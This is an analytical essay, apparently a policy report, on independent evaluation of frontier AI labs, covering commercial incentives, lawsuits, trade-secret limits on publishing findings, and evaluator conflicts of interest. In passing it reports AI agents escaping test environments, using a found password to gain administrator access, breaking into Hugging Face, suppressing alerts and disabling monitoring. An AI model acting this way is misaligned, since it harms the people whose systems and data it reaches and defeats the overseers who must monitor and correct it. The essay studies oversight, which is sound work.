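Labs say in their own documents that they fear losing time to rivals. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month because it wanted better protection against theft first. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

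Independent evaluations often need four weeks, and delaying a release that long could postpone a lot of revenue. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites a Bloomberg figure of $16.8 billion for Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.2 billion every four weeks. If a new model raised sales by 10%, a four-week delay would postpone roughly $500 million in revenue, and the lab would permanently lose some of that if customers signed with a competitor in the meantime.

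Outside evaluators have not clearly caused delays on this scale. Anthropic itself chose to pause training. ITPro reported that OpenAI also chose to hold back its next Astra model, because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. The US Commerce Department caused another interruption in June, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes that case. It is a report card on nine AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks.

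A lab worried about delay has a strong reason to resist a long test before release, but a much weaker reason to refuse embedded evaluators, who can work while training and sales continue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic takes the same position in its filing as Amodei does in his September essay, which is that it will host embedded evaluators even if other labs do not, but will slow down only with the rest of the industry. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, some of them citing what competitors might do. Labs seem to think that slowing down requires coordination, but at least one thinks it can host evaluators without it.

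Labs sometimes accept a commercial cost for the sake of safety, a motive that the payoffs in a simple game leave out. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin faulted Anthropic for saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including aggressive filtering of biological content and the delay of a model called Mythos. When Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

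### Whether rivals profit from a lab's faults

Labs face a prisoner's dilemma over outside testing only if a rival gains a lot when a lab's problems become public. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was a highly public AI failure, so if that condition holds, Anthropic should have been one of the main beneficiaries.

Anthropic does not seem to have gained much. Its revenue grew 45% in the quarter when the breach became public, which Mowshowitz considered poor by the company's standards, and he wrote that it had struggled relative to OpenAI. He attributed this to customers' dislike of several Claude models, data retention problems with another, and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. He did not include either company's safety record in his explanation. This is only one commentator's reading, and the quarter is not a clean test because Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own models during it.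 Still, these figures show little sign of the gain of 3.

Anthropic's S-1 warns investors that an incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", even if Anthropic's own models were not to blame, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Prospectuses routinely list remote risks, but this one soon materialised. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the break-in by OpenAI's agents, but four of OpenAI's competitors must also answer the complaint.

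If this spillover is larger than the business a rival wins, labs gain from helping one another avoid accidents, and the game is closer to coordination than to a dilemma. But while a break-in frightens legislators about the whole industry, a table showing that Birch's monitors miss twice as much as Alder's mainly helps Alder's sales. OpenAI complained that California had singled it out over a problem that every major lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A lab that fears being singled out should prefer a shared evaluator that avoids rankings, as METR did in its pilot.

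### Investors, customers and insurers

A lab that sells shares to the public must disclose more than a private one. American companies have to tell prospective investors about their main risks, and Anthropic used 93 of its filing's 335 pages to describe them. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had used 38 pages of more than 250. Hindustan Times, drawing on Reuters, reports that Anthropic's public filing contained more risk disclosures than a confidential draft.

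Anthropic told investors that four models had reached outside computer systems during safety tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. In one session, a model found a stored password, gained administrator access to somebody else's system and reached an individual's personal data. Because Anthropic has already disclosed these incidents, it has less to lose when an evaluator describes them too. But it has more to lose if the evaluator's account differs, since it also told investors that it had found no evidence of the models deliberately trying to escape human oversight. The company also blamed a testing partner for leaving the internet connection on, which gives labs another reason to be cautious about outside testers.

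Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO despite the risks listed in its filing, and its shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offering price of $83. That rise is weak evidence that investors don't care about safety, because the risks had been public well before the company set the price. Investors may have judged the risks acceptable or believed that Anthropic was handling them better than its rivals. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety, which he called a governance issue (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Nothing in the listing shows that investors demanded a report from an outside evaluator.

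Customers could put a price on refusal by asking for an independent report before signing a contract. Insurers could do it by charging untested labs more. If a lab expected to pay an extra $50 million a year for cover without a test, and the test cost $20 million in staff time and delay, the premium alone would settle the matter. (Both figures are invented.)

Insurers can reward testing with lower premiums only for risks they are willing to cover. The advocacy groups' complaint notes that Anthropic, in an amended filing of 10 November, warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the insurance industry could underwrite. Insurance could therefore encourage tests for ordinary problems, such as a model leaking a client's data, but it gives labs little reason to seek tests for loss of control, because passing them would not lower any premium.

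### When a report becomes evidence

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from. He calls the Hugging Face attack foreseeable. OpenAI had called it a "warning shot" and promised better controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

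The case shows how candour can be used against a lab. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites an OpenAI research report finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also includes OpenAI's admission to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

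A lawyer reading this might advise other labs to write less down and let fewer outsiders in. But secrecy did not protect OpenAI either, since Bonta also accuses it of stonewalling. He says it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI defended itself by pointing to the independent reports it had published. The state used the company's disclosures against it and also complained that it disclosed too little. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

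The money at stake is hard to estimate. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, OpenAI's two named entities would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. The court could count violations differently, for example by including misleading statements to customers. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order changes to how the company works. Either could cost far more than the penalties.

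An outside test creates a legal risk for a lab that doesn't act on the results. Florida's attorney general accused OpenAI in June of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings" about ChatGPT (SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). If an evaluator tells Alder in March that a monitor is broken and Alder fixes it in April, the report is evidence of care. If the monitor is still broken when an agent escapes in July, the same report helps the plaintiff. Litigation should therefore deter careless labs from testing more than careful ones, so anyone who knew that a lab had refused testing would have some reason to suspect it was careless. But even a careful lab may have more findings than it can fix in time, and its lawyers may prefer an evaluator who reports privately.

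### A comparison that labs cannot refuse

The Future of Life Institute can include a company in its index without the company's agreement. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using mostly public evidence. The indicators range from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. The institute also sent the companies a voluntary survey.

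| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (A = 4.0) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

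The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores, as the unravelling argument with a disclosure cost would predict. But the scoring method may explain part of this pattern, because answering the survey is itself one of the indicators and the answers gave reviewers more evidence to credit. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, only one of which answered, also finished just 0.01 apart, so whether a company answered hardly marks a gap in quality.

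The index gives labs some credit for outside testing. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment partly because it had worked with a variety of external testers. But its overall grade still fell, and a customer who looked only at that grade would not have noticed the credit.

There is little sign that the index has changed what companies do. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one improved, three stayed the same and four got worse. The most likely example of an effect is Meta, which rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But the institute links the industry's fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in America and Europe, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh even though it published one too. Reviewers also criticised the leading labs for retreating from their promises to pause. The grades are also an imperfect measure of conduct,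 because the institute added two indicators between editions, on safety incidents and military use.

Stanford CRFM, which published the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, has produced another public scorecard, which awards points for individual disclosures, such as how a company acquired its training data. Scorecards like these prevent labs from dropping out unnoticed, because everyone can see which ones failed to answer. But the scorers cannot check a lab's logs or other internal evidence without the lab's help.

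### How to tell which game the labs are in

OpenAI let in outside assessors after Anthropic did, as a lab would in a coordination game. This is only weak evidence of such a game, because OpenAI announced the assessors on the day California sued, had already signed the White House Accord, and offered narrower access than Anthropic.

Google, Meta and xAI will provide a better test, because Anthropic and OpenAI have already let METR in and fear of going first no longer explains a refusal. All three will probably hire some auditor by the deadline of 31 December, but that would be weak evidence, because they also have reason to avoid breaking a promise to the White House. It would be more informative if they accepted terms that the Accord does not require, such as an evaluator that also works for their rivals, no veto over its report and a public notice if they withdraw. If they do so without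 new legal pressure, the labs are probably in a coordination game. If they refuse, and their sales staff start quoting METR's criticism of Anthropic to customers, the prisoner's dilemma is the better description.

Labs prefer mutual testing to no testing in both games, so a lab could sincerely promise in either one to accept testing if everyone else does. That promise therefore would not show which game the labs are in. The games differ in what a lab would do once a rival has committed to testing and can no longer back out.

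Evidence for unravelling would have to come from customers, insurers and investors offering worse terms to a lab they knew had declined outside testing. They cannot do that while refusals stay private. METR could change this by publishing the list of companies it has invited before its next industry assessment begins.

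## Whether findings can be published without exposing trade secrets

Labs will usually let an evaluator publish its conclusions, and often its evidence about how a model behaves. They are much less willing to let it publish evidence about how they build models or why those models are improving. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, it could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Trade secret law gives labs a good reason to keep some of this material confidential, but their contracts with evaluators often let them remove far more than the law protects.

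### What counts as a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have independent economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Nearly any technical or business information can qualify, including a training recipe or a record of failed experiments, which would save a rival from repeating them.

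A fact is not a trade secret merely because it is embarrassing. Suppose that Alder, one of the two invented labs, left a monitor switched off for a week. Knowing this would not help Birch build a better model, so Alder would struggle to persuade a court that it was a trade secret. Alder would have a much easier case for a method that halved its training costs.

Alder would not lose legal protection for that secret by showing it to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. The law requires only reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and an agreement that limits who may see it and what they may do with it is a standard measure. Companies routinely share secrets with suppliers and contractors. If the evaluator breaks the agreement, Alder can sue.

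Publication forfeits the secret, because information known throughout the field no longer meets the definition of a trade secret. If Alder had agreed to the publication, Birch could use whatever it read. If the evaluator had published without permission, a court could award damages, but Alder's competitors would still know the method. A nonprofit evaluator also could not pay the damages for a method worth billions of dollars.

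A report can also hurt a lab without revealing its secret, by helping rivals make the same discovery independently, which the law allows. If an evaluator wrote that a single change in training had produced most of Alder's recent progress, Birch would know to search for a change in training, even without being told what it was.

Contracts often let labs withhold more than trade secret law protects. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. Companies had the same right in METR's spring pilot, as did OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation. This right lets a lab remove information without showing that a rival could profit from it.

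### Secrets held by a regulator

A lab can give a secret to the government without losing its protection as a trade secret, but that protection depends on what the law guaranteed when the lab handed it over. In the leading American case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research on the health and environmental effects of its pesticides, as required to sell them. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses them.

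The outcome depended on when Monsanto submitted its data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for material a company marked as a trade secret, and breaking that guarantee could amount to taking Monsanto's property. From 1978, the law allowed the agency to release health and safety data. Releasing data Monsanto submitted after that was not a taking, because the company knew the terms and chose to sell pesticides anyway.

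Congress could do the same for AI by listing in advance the evidence about risk that a lab must let the public see. The 1978 pesticide law generally kept manufacturing processes secret and limited foreign and multinational competitors' access to data. A pesticide company can publish a toxicity study without explaining how it makes the chemical, but a lab would find it harder to publish evidence about the speed of its research without explaining its methods.

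A legislature's power to demand disclosure is also limited. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredient list for each brand and allowed the state to publish it. A law that forced labs to submit complete training recipes for publication would probably face a similar challenge.

Journalists and rivals cannot easily get a lab's secrets from government files through a public-records request, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner does not have to prove that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm.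 A separate criminal law forbids federal employees from disclosing trade secrets without authorisation.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. They may request only the data strictly necessary to assess a risk, and must protect it against cyberattacks. The article makes exceptions, including for disclosures that reveal wrongdoing in order to protect the general public interest. If the European Commission's AI Office examined a lab's training records, it could act on them and still be unable to publish most of what it saw.

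American law also protects an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. An evaluator's employee who found evidence of a crime could therefore go to the authorities despite a confidentiality agreement. But a dangerous model may not violate any law, in which case this protection would not apply.

### Secrets that also bear on risk

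The dispute is hard to settle because evaluators assessing risk have reason to want all the main kinds of technical information that labs guard for its commercial value.

| What labs guard | Why a rival would want it | How it bears on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | To copy improvements without paying for the failed experiments | Training may reward deception or suppress signs of it, and better methods may speed up progress |
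| Architecture | To build a cheaper or more capable model | It affects whether a model can do complicated reasoning without writing it down |
| Compute use | To learn which lines of research the lab considers promising | It shows whether progress depends on more computing power, and how much of that power goes to safety |
| Scores of unreleased models | To learn how far ahead the lab is | They indicate what agents inside the company can already do |
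| Raw chains of thought | To train another model to imitate the reasoning | They may show that a model suspected a test or considered breaking a rule |

Including the scores of unreleased models changed METR's results. Anthropic had estimated in the technical document for Haiku 5.5 that it was improving its models 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's figure was 1.9, and METR attributed the increase to including new models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone looking only at the public models could still have explained the data as one sudden jump followed by a return to the old pace, but the internal models made that explanation hard to believe.

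Labs guard some information that has little to do with risk, such as customer data. For many questions about control over agents, the information needed to assess risk overlaps little with trade secrets, because an evaluator could report how many agents a lab monitors without giving rivals a better training method. The overlap is largest for questions about the speed of AI research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

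METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because a large speedup could produce dangerous capabilities suddenly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

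The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depended heavily on the method, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They said that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. They also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months.

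METR published those conclusions on 5 November without Anthropic altering them. Anthropic also let it publish the trend in benchmark scores and informal staff polls about productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR gave the months when three unreleased models finished training, under substitute codenames. So Anthropic considered some facts about unreleased models safe to publish.

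METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. A table in METR's assessment lists what its team saw but could not describe. Bot Mutiny summarises the missing material as important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Readers can check some conclusions more easily than others. A statistician can use the published scores to argue that METR chose the wrong model of how hard the tasks were, but nobody outside can examine the claim about obstacles in the same way. METR said that its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detail, and that it was not confident in its final view. Without that detail, readers cannot tell whether its last revision was right.

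The redacted evidence was also open to interpretation. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it into one picture. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a difficult scientific question as well as its honesty. METR said that the public had to rely on that judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that its report did not achieve transparency about the evidence. Six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued that readers should not have to take evaluators' scientific judgements on trust.

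### Anthropic's two reasons

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduced, he said Anthropic had not revealed what was driving the speedup because the information was commercially sensitive and because publishing it could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

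The safety reason is serious. If Anthropic has found a way to double the speed of its research, publishing the method could do the same for several other labs, and few of the people asking for more evidence about rapid progress would want that. But the reason is also convenient for Anthropic, because nearly any method that would speed up a rival is commercially valuable. Outsiders cannot tell from the redactions alone whether safety or commercial advantage mattered more.

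Anthropic could make the safety reason for the redactions more credible by showing the full evidence to people who do not build frontier models. For example, university scientists could read the redacted pages under a confidentiality agreement and publish their own judgement of METR's conclusions. This would not speed up any competitor unless someone leaked the material. If Anthropic refused such an arrangement, commercial caution would look like a better explanation for the redactions.

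### What the private version of a report revealed

METR also reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, with access to both the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

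METR calculated a 1.97-fold speedup on one leading indicator, using numbers from the private version of the report. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration that was happening, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

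The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure, but the wording mattered because Anthropic has a policy threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the August report would have had little reason to suspect this. METR corrected that impression about three months late, but did so without publishing any of the private report's methods, which shows that an evaluator's access can help readers even when most of the evidence stays secret.

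Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. This left a gap in the evidence that was unrelated to redaction. Readers know about the check only because METR was able to mention it.

### The October dispute over editorial control

The argument over publication became public a month before the November assessment. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, and had wanted strict editorial control as recently as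 5 October. One of those people said that by 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have changed.

According to these people, the labs feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff might carry information to rivals. One protection discussed was having lab employees watch the evaluators work. This could make leaks less likely, but employees would also be less likely to tell evaluators about something worrying with a colleague listening.

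Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

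Neither reply fully contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and the terms it announced on 15 October made the same division, letting METR publish freely but requiring SecureBio to get approval. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a company can weaken a report considerably by removing the evidence and leaving the conclusion. One existing contract, seen by Reuters, can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Technology companies commonly ask for such clauses. How much they restrict an evaluator depends on how broadly the contract defines "confidential".

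In a public letter in September, evaluators had asked for independent control of findings, broad access to labs and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The letter gives evaluators a common position, but a lab can still choose a firm that did not sign it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so.

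### Access and redaction in the Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face shows how much an evaluator can publish about an incident. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts of the agents' activity only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written the report from a less complete record, and OpenAI would not have needed to redact the missing part.

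OpenAI then redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. The two groups also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they say the report lost nothing else that mattered to its conclusions. Both defended their findings and spoke well of the access they eventually got. They also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting.

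Cotra thought the report got "pretty far" towards transparency about evidence, and that a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could. METR could not claim the same for its November assessment, which was about Anthropic's progress in training better models. An incident report mostly describes what agents did, and a rival learns little about training a better model from reading that agents broke into a server.

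METR's other recent work also suggests that a review's subject affects redactions at least as much as the contract does. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. In September, Anthropic had the right to edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and METR (2026) approved the final text. A year earlier, METR removed some material from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that the removals did not affect the evaluation's conclusions or tone.

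| METR's work | What the company could do | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Review the report before publication | METR removed some details, with no effect on its conclusions |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redact non-public information | OpenAI made redactions; METR and Redwood also edited tone and emphasis |
| Claude Opus 5.5 summary, September 2026 | Review and edit the text | METR approved the final version |
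| Review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part | Minor changes, no redactions |
| Acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the strongest formal right over the misalignment review and removed nothing, but it removed a great deal from the acceleration assessment under a weaker right. Vetoes can still do harm. An evaluator may soften a draft because it knows the company can block it, and the table would not include a report that a company did block.

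### Ways to show readers more

The most direct remedy is to limit redactions to narrow categories. Anthropic's October terms for METR's embedded work limit them to categories such as customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Estimates of algorithmic progress do not clearly fall into any of these, so METR might have been able to publish much more of its November evidence under the October terms. But McCandlish said that the acceleration work was separate from the embedded programme, and Anthropic has not yet shown that it would allow such evidence to be published. Even a narrow category can include an important fact, as architecture did in METR's spring pilot.

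A public statement of what the lab removed, and whether it mattered, at least lets readers know that the evidence is incomplete. METR's table did this in November, but METR found some of the redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to protect. Such a statement can also miss material that the lab never put in the document. Anthropic's February risk report contained no specific redactions, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) does not address whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out.

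An evaluator can check a lab's redactions better if it reads the unredacted version and has the right to dispute what the lab removes. METR (2025) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risks and found that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. According to UA.News, the October terms also let METR dispute a removal in public. This right puts some pressure on a lab that redacts too much.

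But the disputed information stays secret, and nobody decides who was right. METR has also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A neutral referee with authority over both sides would reduce that problem, and the FRONTIER Act's procedure for reviewing redactions is close to such an arrangement.

In a dispute over redactions, a common evaluator would know better than anyone else which ones were unnecessary, but it often couldn't prove this without revealing another lab's secrets. Suppose Alder redacts a training method, and the evaluator knows from its work at Birch that Birch already uses the same one. The method would then be worth much less to Birch than Alder believes, which would give the evaluator good grounds for objecting. But it could not explain those grounds without revealing that Birch uses the method.

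Giving the government a fuller version of the findings would let officials who don't sell models check the evaluator's conclusions. The law already protects trade secrets held by the government reasonably well, and labs that signed the EU code's safety chapter send the AI Office more detail than they publish. This approach suits evidence about rapid progress, because officials can act on the evidence without publishing a method for rivals to copy. But the public would have to trust the officials' judgement as well as the evaluator's, and the officials would need enough expertise to notice a mistake.

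Delayed release would eventually let outside scientists see the evidence itself. Trade secrets about training lose value as rivals catch up, so Alder might agree to publish a method in a year that it would refuse to publish now. METR could then discover that it had misread something, and readers could judge how reliable its earlier verdicts were.

Evidence about risk also becomes less useful over time. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, a six-month delay covers as much progress as a year used to. By the time outsiders could challenge METR's view that no major obstacle lay ahead, the company might have trained several more models with help from the ones METR had studied. Brinsa similarly argues about disclosure in general that once models help build their successors, oversight has to happen during the wait before publication. Delayed publication is therefore more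 useful for checking an evaluator's record than for deciding whether a lab should slow down.

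## Whether one evaluator can work inside rival labs

Even if a lab redacts every secret from an evaluator's report, some may still leak because the evaluator's staff remember what they read. Labs raised this concern when they negotiated terms for embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. ITPro reports that OpenAI's new assessors can receive source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). METR, one of those assessors, also has six people inside Anthropic.

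### How a secret could reach a rival

An evaluator can leak a secret without meaning to. Suppose a researcher assesses one lab, Alder, in the spring and learns that it tried a promising training method three times and gave up. In the summer she assesses a rival, Birch, where an engineer tells her about plans to try the same method. She says nothing about Alder, but if she looks doubtful or asks whether Birch has a fallback, the engineer may guess why, which could save Birch months.

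The researcher could also go to work for Birch. Labs pay much more than nonprofits and want to hire the people who are best at judging a training run. An evaluator can promise Alder not to send her to Birch, but it has little power over her once she resigns. California, where Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters, voids most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Her confidentiality agreement would still bind her, but Alder would have to prove that Birch got an idea from her.

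A rival lab might buy the evaluator. OpenAI and Google reportedly began winding down their work with Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it, according to TIME's *How Meta's $14 Billion Deal Upended the AI Data Industry*. Garrett Lord, who runs a Scale competitor, told the magazine that labs did not want one another to learn what data they used. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. METR is a nonprofit, so it has no shares for a lab to buy.

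Labs can ask an evaluator to guard its files against hackers, but what its advice reveals is harder to control, because giving advice is part of its job. If METR finds that agents can evade a monitor at OpenAI, it would naturally look for the same weakness at Anthropic. Anthropic would then learn something about OpenAI's defences, and both labs would be safer. But advising a lab to drop a line of research because it went badly at a rival would give away a commercial secret. Contracts could let evaluators reuse what they learn about security flaws, without naming the source, but forbid them to reuse what they learn about training methods.

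### What each safeguard costs

An evaluator can put separate teams on separate labs, so that nobody who has read Alder's training records works on Birch. But somebody has to see both labs' results to compare them. In METR's spring pilot, the industry-wide conclusions depended on private information from all four companies. An evaluator could limit this risk by having a few senior people write the comparison from summaries that each lab had checked. Those people would miss anything the summaries left out, and they would be the employees a rival most wanted to hire.

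Reuters reports that labs and evaluators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If the ban applied to individuals, METR could still send different people to each lab. If it applied to organisations, a common evaluator would have to embed at one lab after another. With six labs and four months at each, it would return to each lab only every two years. METR's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that both labs can accept the same organisation if it sends different people to each.

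Disclosing conflicts is a milder rule. OpenAI said in September that labs and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts. A lab that knows an assessor used to work for its rival can ask for somebody else, but disclosure alone doesn't exclude anyone. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* goes further on financial conflicts, since Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating. That rule still wouldn't exclude a researcher who owned no shares in Birch but remembered how Birch trained its last model.

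A cooling-off period keeps that researcher away from Birch's rivals until her knowledge is out of date. Six months may be long enough for benchmark scores but too short for a training method that still gives Birch an advantage. During that time, the evaluator has to pay her and find her work that involves no lab's secrets.

Labs can also control the conditions evaluators work under. In the three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring last summer, METR and Redwood Research sent one researcher each. OpenAI staff accompanied both on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These rules make it hard to copy files, though researchers can still remember what they read. Using the lab's devices also lets the lab see every search an evaluator runs. The evidence stays with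 the lab, so an evaluator who later doubted a finding would have to ask permission to look again.

Finally, a lab can decide which people the evaluator sends and whom they meet. OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team, and Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A lab could use this power to keep out someone who had just left a rival's project, or to keep out its best-informed critic, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done. A neutral rule, such as barring anyone who had worked inside a competitor in the past six months, would protect the lab's secrets without letting it choose whom to exclude.

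### How many people an evaluator would need

An evaluator with teams of six at six companies would need 36 people, and more if staff had to wait out a cooling-off period between labs. Apollo's stay at OpenAI will last four months. If every team stayed that long and then waited six months, each person would be inside a lab for four of every ten months, so the evaluator would need 36 × 10 ÷ 4 = 90 people.

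| Length of each stay | No cooling-off | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
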